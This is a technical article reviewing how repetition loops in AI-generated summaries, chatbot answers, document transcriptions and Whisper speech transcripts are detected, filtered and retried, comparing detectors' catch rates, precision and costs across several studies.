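Showing nothing works best when the user hasn't asked for a summary and the original is easy to reach, as in Chat. If the filter wrongly rejects a good summary there, the user loses only some convenience. If the user has asked for a summary, the product should at least show a message that none is available.

Generating a summary again can fix a failure caused by chance. Users can do this with the refresh button in Docs, and a program could do it automatically whenever it detects a loop. The program would have to change something, such as the random choices in sampling, because greedy decoding normally produces the same text again.

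A second attempt helps less when failures are concentrated in certain documents. Suppose 1% of first drafts loop and the detector catches them all. If every document carries the same 1% risk on each attempt, only 0.01% of documents will fail twice. But if one document in 50 causes a loop half the time and the others never do, 1% of first drafts will still loop, and 0.5% of documents will fail twice. Retrying with a ban on repeated phrases might stop more loops, but such bans can also turn a repeated sentence into a false one, so the new draft needs checking against the source as well as for repetition.

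A system can also quote the source if its summary fails. Google Cloud's search service requires developers who request a summary to request extracted passages too, so an application could show those instead. News articles suit this approach particularly well because their first three sentences often make a decent summary, as ROUGE scores on CNN/DailyMail suggest.

Extracting sentences works much less well for chats. "Yes, Thursday works" means little without the question before it, and a quoted sentence can mislead if the summary leaves out a later correction. Extracted sentences can also repeat one another when the source repeats itself, so the program should check them for duplicates too.

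## Testing simple detectors of repetition loops

Google has published no detection or false-alarm rate for the filters in its summary products. De Negri and colleagues measured both rates for repetition loops, but in chatbot responses rather than summaries. They compared simple rules, such as counting repeated phrases, with small classifiers that take the model's internal state as input.

### The responses and their labels

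The models were Apertus, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model generated ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts on mathematics, programming, medical reasoning and following instructions. A response could have at most 4,096 tokens. Five of the seven prompt sources supplied 1,701 prompts for training the detectors, 364 for setting thresholds and 365 for the main test. The other two, one on programming and one on medicine, supplied 1,200 prompts for a second test on unfamiliar material.

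A response counted as a loop only if the repetition lasted until the length limit, so only responses that had reached the limit needed a label. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, read each of these, decided whether it was a loop, and quoted the words where the repetition began. Human reviewers rarely overturned its verdicts in the two test sets, but they moved the starting point of 26% of the confirmed loops from Apertus, 8% from Llama and 13% from Mistral. Only one person reviewed each response, so the study doesn't show how often two reviewers would agree.

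In the main test, 116 of about 3,650 Apertus responses were loops (3.2%). The rates for Llama and Mistral were 7.8% and 8.6%.

### How each detector works

Each detector scores the response after every token, using only what the model has produced so far, and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. De Negri and colleagues set the thresholds so that at most 5% of the sound responses in the threshold-setting group would trigger an alarm.

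- The length rule raises an alarm when the response reaches 4,096 tokens.
- The repeated-n-gram rule counts how often the latest n tokens have occurred together so far. The score is 1 − 1/c, where c is the count. A first occurrence scores 0, a second 0.5 and a tenth 0.9.
- Windowed seq-rep-n is the usual share of duplicate n-grams, calculated only on the most recent tokens. A long, sound opening therefore can't hide a later loop.
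- rep/ℓ is the share of recent tokens that also occur among the ℓ tokens before them. If a text consists of "The mayor resigned today" written twice, four of its eight words are repeats, so the score is 0.5. Because rep/ℓ looks at single tokens, it can pick up a loop whose wording changes slightly, but common words raise it too.
- Two confidence detectors look for unusually certain predictions. One averages −log p over recent tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote, and scores 1 ÷ (1 + average). Tokens with a probability of 0.5 give a score of 0.59, and tokens with 0.95 give 0.95. The other uses entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens.
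- A linear probe is a small classifier that multiplies each number in the model's hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

If a probe takes two hidden numbers, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1, its total is (1.5 × 2) + (0.5 × −1) − 1 = 1.5. The logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1.5)), converts this total to a score of 0.82. De Negri and colleagues trained their probes to give high scores starting 256 tokens before a loop begins, so that the probes might warn of it.

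A frozen probe reads hidden states that the model already computes. An adapted probe also includes small trained additions to the layers below it, which make an approaching loop easier to recognise. Because the original model must stay unchanged, the adapted probe requires running part of the network a second time.

### How many loops the detectors caught

The table shows the share of loops that triggered an alarm in the main test, and how many of those alarms came before the loop began. It also includes random alarms, which flag tokens by chance, for comparison.

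| Detector | Caught: Apertus | Caught: Llama | Caught: Mistral | Early: Apertus | Early: Llama | Early: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 32% | 29% | 35% | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Length rule | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Repeated n-grams | 99% | 81% | 91% | 14% | 30% | 7% |
| Windowed seq-rep-n | 93% | 99% | 100% | 30% | 36% | 20% |
| rep/ℓ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 27% | 36% | 20% |
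| Confidence (−log p) | 100% | 94% | 98% | 13% | 10% | 5% |
| Frozen probe | 100% | 100% | 99% | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| Adapted probe | 100% | 100% | 99% | 72% | 58% | 39% |

The length rule had an AUROC of about 0.999 on all three models, partly because a response had to reach the 4,096-token limit to count as a loop, so the rule was bound to catch every loop. The more informative result is that it flagged only 0.1% to 0.2% of sound responses, since these models rarely needed that many tokens for a good answer. With a much lower limit, the rule would flag many more good answers.

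AUROC is generally a poor guide here, because even random alarms had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.90. Looping responses are the longest, so they have the most chances of a high score.

The repeated-n-gram rule did worst on Llama, where it missed 19% of loops. Its results were the same whether De Negri and colleagues allowed 5% or 10% false alarms. At 5%, it was probably already flagging any sequence that occurred twice, so a lower threshold would have flagged everything. It looked for 96-token sequences, and a loop that changes a word or number on each pass may never repeat one exactly. rep/ℓ doesn't require a sequence to repeat exactly, which may be why it caught nearly all the loops.

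The simple rules also save computation. On each model, the median alarm from the repeated-n-gram rule came 150 to 190 tokens into the loop. The length rule reacts only when the response reaches its maximum length, typically about 3,000 to 3,700 tokens into the loop.

### Precision when loops are rare

On Apertus, rep/ℓ caught all 116 loops and flagged 4.8% of sound responses. There were about 3,534 sound responses, so it flagged about 170 of them:

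precision = 116 ÷ (116 + 170) = 41%.

The length rule also caught all 116 loops but wrongly flagged only about 7 sound responses, a false-alarm rate of 0.2%. Its precision was about 94% (116 ÷ 123).

A stricter threshold makes rep/ℓ work much better. When De Negri and colleagues allowed only 1% false alarms, it still caught 98% of the Apertus loops while flagging only about 35 good responses. About three quarters of the flagged responses were loops. A system using this threshold would miss two loops but keep about 135 more good responses.

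On the unfamiliar prompts, only 24 of about 12,000 Apertus responses were loops, and rep/ℓ with the original threshold caught all of them. It flagged just 1.5% of sound responses, but that was about 180 responses, so its precision was about 12%. A company therefore has to measure how often its own summariser loops before it can predict how many good summaries a filter will discard.

Low precision matters less if flagged responses are only passed to a second check. In the main test, rep/ℓ flagged about 286 of 3,650 Apertus responses at the looser threshold. A slower check, such as using a language model to judge whether the text is really looping, would then be needed for only 8% of responses.

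### Warning before a loop begins

On Apertus and Llama, the frozen probe raised most of its alarms on looping responses before the loop began. The median alarm came 172 tokens before the loop on Apertus and 137 before it on Llama, but 108 tokens after the loop began on Mistral. None of the simpler detectors gave advance warning much more often than random alarms did. This makes sense because the text contains no repetition from the loop until the first cycle is complete, and the model's confidence rises only once it starts copying.

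AUROC doesn't measure this difference in timing, because it uses only the highest score in each response. De Negri and colleagues showed this by shuffling the scores within each response. This left the highest scores and the AUROC unchanged, but for the three probes they tried, the share of early alarms rose from 24–43% to about 95%. When they instead erased every score except the highest, the share fell to 1% or 2%.

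The probes' early warnings may partly reflect the length of the response. Loops on Apertus and Llama usually began after most sound responses had already ended, and the probes raised more flags on sound responses as these grew longer. With only 1% false alarms permitted, no detector warned before most loops on any model.

The probes' early warnings were also inconsistent on unfamiliar prompts. The frozen probe's share of early alarms dropped to 46% on Apertus, 20% on Llama and 12% on Mistral. Llama's adapted probe raised an alarm before 95% of loops in programming answers but only 2% of those in medical answers. A probe trained on chatbot responses might therefore catch most loops early, or almost none, when the same model writes summaries.

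*Circular Reasoning* describes another early-warning method, for models that write out long chains of reasoning. A linear classifier gives each sentence a score x_i, and a running total collects the evidence:

S_i = max(0, S_(i−1) + x_i − r),

where r is the average score in normal text. The alarm sounds when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences. Suppose r is 0.5, the threshold is 2 and the total must exceed it twice in a row. Sentence scores of 0.3, 1.5, 2.0 and 1.0 give totals of 0, 1.0, 2.5 and 3.0, so the alarm sounds at the fourth sentence. One odd sentence is less likely to set it off than a steady run of suspicious ones.

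Across eight models, this method flagged 64% to 76% of loops before they began, on average 1,306 to 1,872 tokens ahead, but it also flagged 24% to 34% of normal responses. Without the requirement that the total stay high, it flagged 72% to 86% of loops early and 40% to 62% of normal responses.

The test used greedy decoding on tasks designed to cause loops, with equal numbers of looping and normal responses, so it doesn't show how many false alarms there would be in ordinary use. On the model with the lowest false-alarm rate, the method warned before 74% of loops and flagged 24% of normal responses. At the same rates on the Apertus responses, it would warn of about 86 loops and flag about 848 normal responses, a precision of 9%.

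Detecting a loop already under way was far easier than predicting one. In the same study, trained classifiers distinguished hidden states inside sentence loops from normal ones with more than 99% accuracy. The study's warning signs may not exist in summaries, however. Reasoning models often wrote phrases such as "But maybe I can try" before a loop, and a summary normally contains no attempts to solve a problem.

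### Cutting off the loop and continuing

A product that checks finished summaries doesn't need early warning, because it can detect a loop afterwards and withhold the summary. Detecting loops during generation is useful if the goal is to save computation or rescue the output, as Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tried to do with reasoning models in *Word Salad Chopper*.

Their linear classifier reads the hidden state at the end of each paragraph. To create training labels, they used a separate model to compare paragraphs by meaning, and marked a paragraph as repetitive if it was almost identical to an earlier one. They labelled everything after the start of a sustained run of such paragraphs as part of the loop. On one 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier's AUROC was 0.95 to 0.99 in seven of eight tests and 0.80 in the other.

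When the system detects two repetitive paragraphs in a row, it cuts them off and prompts the model to finish its answer. On school mathematics problems, cutting alone lowered accuracy from 89.8% to 78.2%, and adding the prompt restored it to 89.7%. Some answers fell into another loop after the prompt, so the system gives the model only a small, fixed number of extra tokens.

A summariser could do the same, and might lose less from the cut, since the sentences before a loop can already be a usable summary. But the model may not have covered the rest of the document before the loop began, so the shortened summary would still need checking for missing content.

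### Why the results may not hold for short summaries

None of these experiments tested summaries. De Negri and colleagues also counted a response as sound if it repeated itself and then stopped normally. A short summary with one duplicated sentence would therefore have counted as sound, and flagging it would have been a false alarm.

Their settings also suit long responses. The repeated-n-gram rule used sequences of 24 tokens on Apertus, 64 on Mistral and 96 on Llama. If a news summary repeats a 14-word sentence, the copied sequence has perhaps 18 tokens, so the rule would miss it on all three models. Windowed seq-rep-n and rep/ℓ would register the copy, but their thresholds were calibrated on windows of at least 1,024 tokens, while the average CNN/DailyMail summary has 56 tokens.

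Other definitions of a loop are stricter still. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) requires some sequence of 30 tokens to occur at least 20 times. A repeated 20-token sentence would have to fill 30 + 19 × 20 = 410 tokens to qualify. The detector in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) checks for one dominant token, heavily repeated n-grams or a loop at the end of the text, and is designed to ignore milder repetition. Such rules are sensible for catching runaway output with few false alarms, but they do not flag ordinary duplicated sentences.

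*SEAHORSE* (2023), a collection of 96,645 summaries in six languages, provides better evidence on short summaries. Without seeing the articles, trained annotators judged whether each summary repeated information unnecessarily. When several annotators judged the same summary, they agreed 97% of the time. They found no needless repetition in 97% of the human-written summaries, 98% of those by a fine-tuned version of Google's PaLM model, and only 43% of those by a small model whose training had been stopped early.

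A 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on these judgements detected repetition with an AUROC of 0.98, and a 1.2-billion-parameter version reached 0.97. This is strong evidence that a program can learn to recognise repetition in short summaries. But the test included poor summaries from undertrained models, which are probably easier to detect than occasional repetition by a good model. *SEAHORSE* also reports no precision or false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how many good summaries a filter based on these models would discard.

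*LCFO* (2024) tested a measure that takes much less computation on the English part of the same collection: the share of one- to three-word sequences that appear more than once. Its correlation with the judgement that a summary was free of repetition was −0.59 for summaries of how-to guides, and −0.31 and −0.27 for two sets of news summaries. The correlation should be negative, since more repeated words should mean fewer favourable judgements.

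Counting may work better on news than the weaker figures suggest, because correlation with a yes-or-no label is limited when one answer is rare. If 5% of summaries were repetitive, even a perfect detector could reach a correlation of only about 0.38. The figures still can't be converted into a detection rate.

*LCFO* also tried comparing the meaning of each sentence with that of the most similar other sentence in the summary. On the how-to guides, this worked about as well as counting, with a correlation of −0.57 with the judgements, but on news there was almost no correlation. Two thirds of the summaries in the collection have only one sentence, so there is nothing to compare it with. A filter for short summaries would need to look for repetition within sentences as well as between them.

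## Filtering looping output in document transcription

Models that transcribe page images write text token by token, as summarisers do, and can also get stuck in loops. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Reflection converted PDF documents into text to train its language model, Beam. The transcription model sometimes looped, particularly on blank, degraded or very dense pages, so Reflection built a filter to keep loops out of the training data. Reflection used the filter at large scale and has published its precision and false-alarm rate.

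### What the filter measures

The filter examines the finished transcript of each page. Its core is a logistic regression with nine measurements:

- the lowest compression ratio (compressed size divided by original size) of any ending of the text
- the longest string that occurs more than once, as a share of the text, after masking the digits so that "Item 41" and "Item 42" match
- the longest runs of identical lines, identical words and identical table cells (three measurements)
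- the share of rows taken up by the most common row, and the share of rows that are duplicates
- the share of the text taken up by the most common word pair, and by the most common four-word sequence

Checking the ending of a page matters because a long, normal opening can hide a loop. Suppose a page has 3,000 characters of normal text, which compress to 1,620 bytes, followed by 3,000 characters of one repeated sentence, which compress to 100 bytes. The compression ratio is 1,720 ÷ 6,000 = 0.29 for the whole page, but 100 ÷ 3,000 = 0.03 for the repeated ending. A separate rule can flag a page on the ending's ratio alone.

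Runaway counting needs a separate test because a list that continues "Item 41, Item 42, Item 43" never repeats a line exactly. The filter finds the longest series of whole numbers with the same prefix and a constant upward step, and another rule flags implausibly long series.

### Telling loops from tables

A correctly transcribed table can have dozens of identical cells, so a single threshold for repetition would either discard good tables or miss loops in prose. The transcription model labels each region of the page by type, such as text, table or equation. The filter finds the page's dominant type and applies a logistic model specific to that type.

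Reflection doesn't publish the weights, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose half the rows on a page are duplicates, and the total is 6 × 0.5 − 2 = 1 for prose and 6 × 0.5 − 5 = −2 for a table. The logistic function turns these totals into scores of 0.73 and 0.12, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag the prose and keep the table.

Exempting repetitive pages from the filter wouldn't work, because such pages can also cause loops. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), which examines transcripts of historical Uruguayan documents, reports that models often fell into repetitive output where a document had long rows of dots or repeated punctuation. A filter that uses only the transcript can't distinguish a table that really had 40 identical rows from one that had 20 that the model doubled.

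### Precision when few pages loop

The filter caught 92.0% of repetitive pages and 99.3% of severe cases. Its precision was 89.5%, and it wrongly flagged 0.06% of clean pages.

If clean pages account for all the false alarms, these figures imply that about 0.55% of pages looped. In a million pages, the filter would catch about 5,060 looping pages, miss 440 and discard 600 clean ones. At the 0.2% loop rate that De Negri and colleagues found on unfamiliar chatbot prompts, its precision would still be about 75%, compared with about 12% for their rep/ℓ detector. That detector had a much higher false-alarm rate.

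However, Reflection doesn't define a "clean" page. If the term excludes pages with a lot of legitimate repetition, the false-alarm rate on tables could be much higher than 0.06%.

The test method would suit any rare fault. A random sample would have contained too few loops to measure how many the filter caught, so Reflection chose more pages from the riskier groups. It then weighted each page by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a page with a 1-in-10 chance counts as 10 pages. This corrects for the uneven sampling, but a single missed loop on a page with a 1-in-1,000 chance would count as 1,000 misses. Reflection gives neither the number of pages in the test nor a margin of error.

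Reflection drops flagged pages and joins the rest, but discards the whole document if more than 10% of its pages contain repetition. A 30-page document can therefore lose three pages, but is discarded if four are flagged. This is reasonable for training data, where a lost page matters little, but someone reading a contract would need to know that a page was missing.

A second filter uses the page images to detect blank or badly faded pages, because the model can generate text even when a page is empty. It has a precision of 98.2% and catches 96.5% of such pages.

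### What loops cost before a filter removes them

Filtering finished pages doesn't recover the computing time used by loops. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) measured this lost time with an open 7-billion-parameter model that handled up to 30 pages at once and could write up to 8,192 tokens per page. They estimated the total time without loops by assigning each looping page the average duration of the other pages.

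| Collection | Total time | Estimated time without loops | Average time per sound page, with a loop running | Average time per sound page, with no loop running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.7 min | 19.5 min | 73.2 s | 54.6 s |
| 2 | 11.2 min | 10.8 min | 52.8 s | 30.8 s |
| 3 | 7.3 min | 4.2 min | 11.4 s | 9.9 s |

A looping page slows down others because its longer output takes up more of the processor's memory, so fewer pages fit at a time. The slowdown ranged from 15% to 71%, although some of the difference could be chance if harder pages happened to coincide with the loops.

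The 42% saving on the third collection is probably unusual. All the pages that weren't looping had finished nearly three minutes before the end, so only looping pages were still running. A busy service would have used the spare capacity for new pages.

Checking for loops during generation and retrying failed pages also take computing time, which Cardoso and colleagues didn't measure. But stopping a loop after 500 tokens instead of 8,192 would save 94% of that page's tokens, so even a fairly slow check could save more time than it takes if loops were common enough.

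Developers can also train the model to loop less. *Typhoon OCR 2* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning of a model for Thai and English documents raised its average loop count on a test collection from 3.0 to 10.3, and that reinforcement learning then lowered it to 2.3. These results resemble those for the summarisers that Li, Xu and colleagues trained. *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026) describes a training penalty for outputs that are too long or end in a short repeated unit.

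Taghadouini, Cavaillès and Aubertin (2026), in *LightOnOCR*, added blank pages to the training data to reduce looping, then used reinforcement learning with a penalty for highly compressible text. The reinforcement learning cut the share of looping outputs from 1.14% to 0.50%. Because they also used compression to count loops, the drop may overstate the improvement. The model could have learned to avoid only the loops that compression detects.

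Fewer loops don't guarantee better transcripts. On one Thai textbook page, the fine-tuned version of Typhoon returned only the page number. *Typhoon OCR 2* points out that counting loops would miss this failure.

### Open and commercial models

In *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition*, Yaqoob, Azfar and Khan (2026) compared two open and two commercial models on 2,465 images of single handwritten lines. They counted a loop when a phrase of one to four words occurred at least three times in a row. The loop rate was 1.66% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.81% for Qwen3-VL-8B, and they reported no loops for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite or Claude Sonnet 5.

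In a second test, the models corrected another program's transcript using the image. Here an output counted as looping if a phrase of two to four words occurred three times, even if not in a row. For Tesseract transcripts, the two Qwen models looped in 3.37% and 1.42% of outputs, and the commercial models again had no loops.

The comparison doesn't show that commercial models are inherently more stable. Yaqoob and colleagues ran the open models at reduced numerical precision, and they say they can't draw any conclusion about the cause because of this and other differences in set-up. Also, finding no loops in 2,465 outputs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.12%.

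In an early trial, a repetition penalty of 1.3 and a ban on repeated trigrams led to invented commentary, so Yaqoob and colleagues used only a mild penalty of 1.05. For five images, Claude Sonnet 5 returned a statement that the handwriting was too hard to read instead of a transcription. A person who inspected those images agreed that they were unusually difficult.

### Whisper's retry rule

Speech recognition offers an older example of compression as a loop detector. OpenAI's Whisper transcribes audio in windows of 30 seconds. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) describes its retry rule:

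1. Whisper first transcribes the window at temperature 0, which means it always favours the most probable words.
2. It checks whether the text's original size is more than 2.4 times its gzip-compressed size, and whether the average log-probability per token is below −1.
3. If either is true, it raises the temperature by 0.2 and tries again, up to a temperature of 1.0.

Only the compression check is aimed at loops, which usually have a high log-probability. Retrying at a higher temperature makes the model less likely to loop but also less likely to be correct, as Whisper's developers acknowledged in a comment quoted in GDELT Project's *Experiments with Whisper ASR Model Parameters Non Determinism Temperature Increment on Fallback*.

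OpenAI's paper doesn't compare 2.4 with other thresholds, and its test of the retries is uninformative. Adding them left the word error rate unchanged to the last printed digit on all seven test collections. That would be a surprising coincidence if the retries had any effect, so that row of the table may be a copying error. However, when GDELT Project turned the retries off for a news broadcast, repeated text replaced more than half the programme.

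*CAST* (Mishra, Bolla and colleagues, 2026) reports how often retries help in a television captioning system. The system's detector flags a phrase only if it occurs at least six times in a row, so it ignores a speaker who says "no no no". It flagged 55 of 9,001 segments. Retrying with Whisper's range of temperatures produced text that passed the detector for 37 of them, and the system then tried splitting the other 18 into shorter pieces. If every repair fails, the system keeps the original text to avoid deleting real words. Nobody checked how many of the 55 were real loops, so the detector's precision is unknown.

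The threshold of 2.4 also doesn't transfer to other setups. The example in Hugging Face's *whisper large v3 turbo* uses 1.35 because that version compresses tokens instead of text. Taghadouini and colleagues flag a page when it compresses to less than 0.13 of its original size, a ratio above 7.7 on Whisper's scale. Text length also affects the ratio, so Whisper's threshold would flag the full news articles in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, which scored 2.62.

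*Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) did vary the thresholds of a different rule, which counts repeated five-word sequences and unusually long outputs. With stricter thresholds, the rule detected fewer loops, but the same versions of the model still looped most.

Some developers may have lost Whisper's compression threshold without noticing, because vLLM, a popular program for running models, doesn't offer it (Zolkepli, 2026, *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*). Even rare loops can raise the error rate substantially. For one Malay version of Whisper, leaving out the roughly 1% of clips with a word or token repeated six or more times in a row cut the error rate on real speech from 60.7% to 33.9%.

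Zolkepli also tested 1,440 recordings in which a sound or word was repeated a known number of times. That Malay version produced at least 73 times too many repetitions in the worst 5% of cases, but wrote nothing for 58% of the recordings. A test that penalised only loops would have scored those empty outputs well.

Whisper's checks are also of little use against invented text. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on Whisper's compression ratio, log-probability and estimate of whether anyone was speaking. Its F1 score for hallucinations, which combines precision with the share of hallucinations caught, was only 23.6%. Only 18 of the 3,611 outputs contained loops, so the study provides almost no evidence of how well the checks detect them.

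### Adapting the filters to summaries

Whisper's rule is applied to text closest in length to a summary. Thirty seconds of speech is about 75 words, not much longer than a typical CNN/DailyMail summary. But compression is a weak signal when only one sentence is repeated. Suppose each sentence has 80 characters, and a new sentence compresses to 50 bytes but a copied one to 5.

| Summary | Original ÷ compressed size | Flagged at 2.4? |
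|---|---|---|
| Four different sentences | 320 ÷ 200 = 1.6 | No |
| Three different sentences and one copy | 320 ÷ 155 = 2.1 | No |
| Three different sentences and two copies | 400 ÷ 160 = 2.5 | Yes |

Lowering the threshold to 2 would catch the single copy here, but some good summaries with long recurring names might also exceed it. Reflection's measure of the longest repeated string would probably work better. In the second summary, that measure would be 80 ÷ 320 = 25%, far more than a recurring name would normally produce. Masking digits would be risky because "Sales rose 5% in 2024" and "Sales rose 7% in 2025" would become identical.

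Summaries are in one respect easier to filter than transcripts. A transcript has to reproduce every repeated table row or chorus in the source, while a summary rarely needs to state the same thing twice. A summary filter can therefore use a much lower threshold than the six repetitions that Mishra and colleagues require.

Checking a second attempt is harder for summaries than for transcripts. A page has essentially one correct transcript, so two independent models that agree are probably right. A second model would also often avoid the first one's loop. Zolkepli found that on real-world clips where one version of Whisper had looped, another looped only 17.2% of the time. Two good summaries, however, can choose different facts and wording, so disagreement between them doesn't show that either is wrong.
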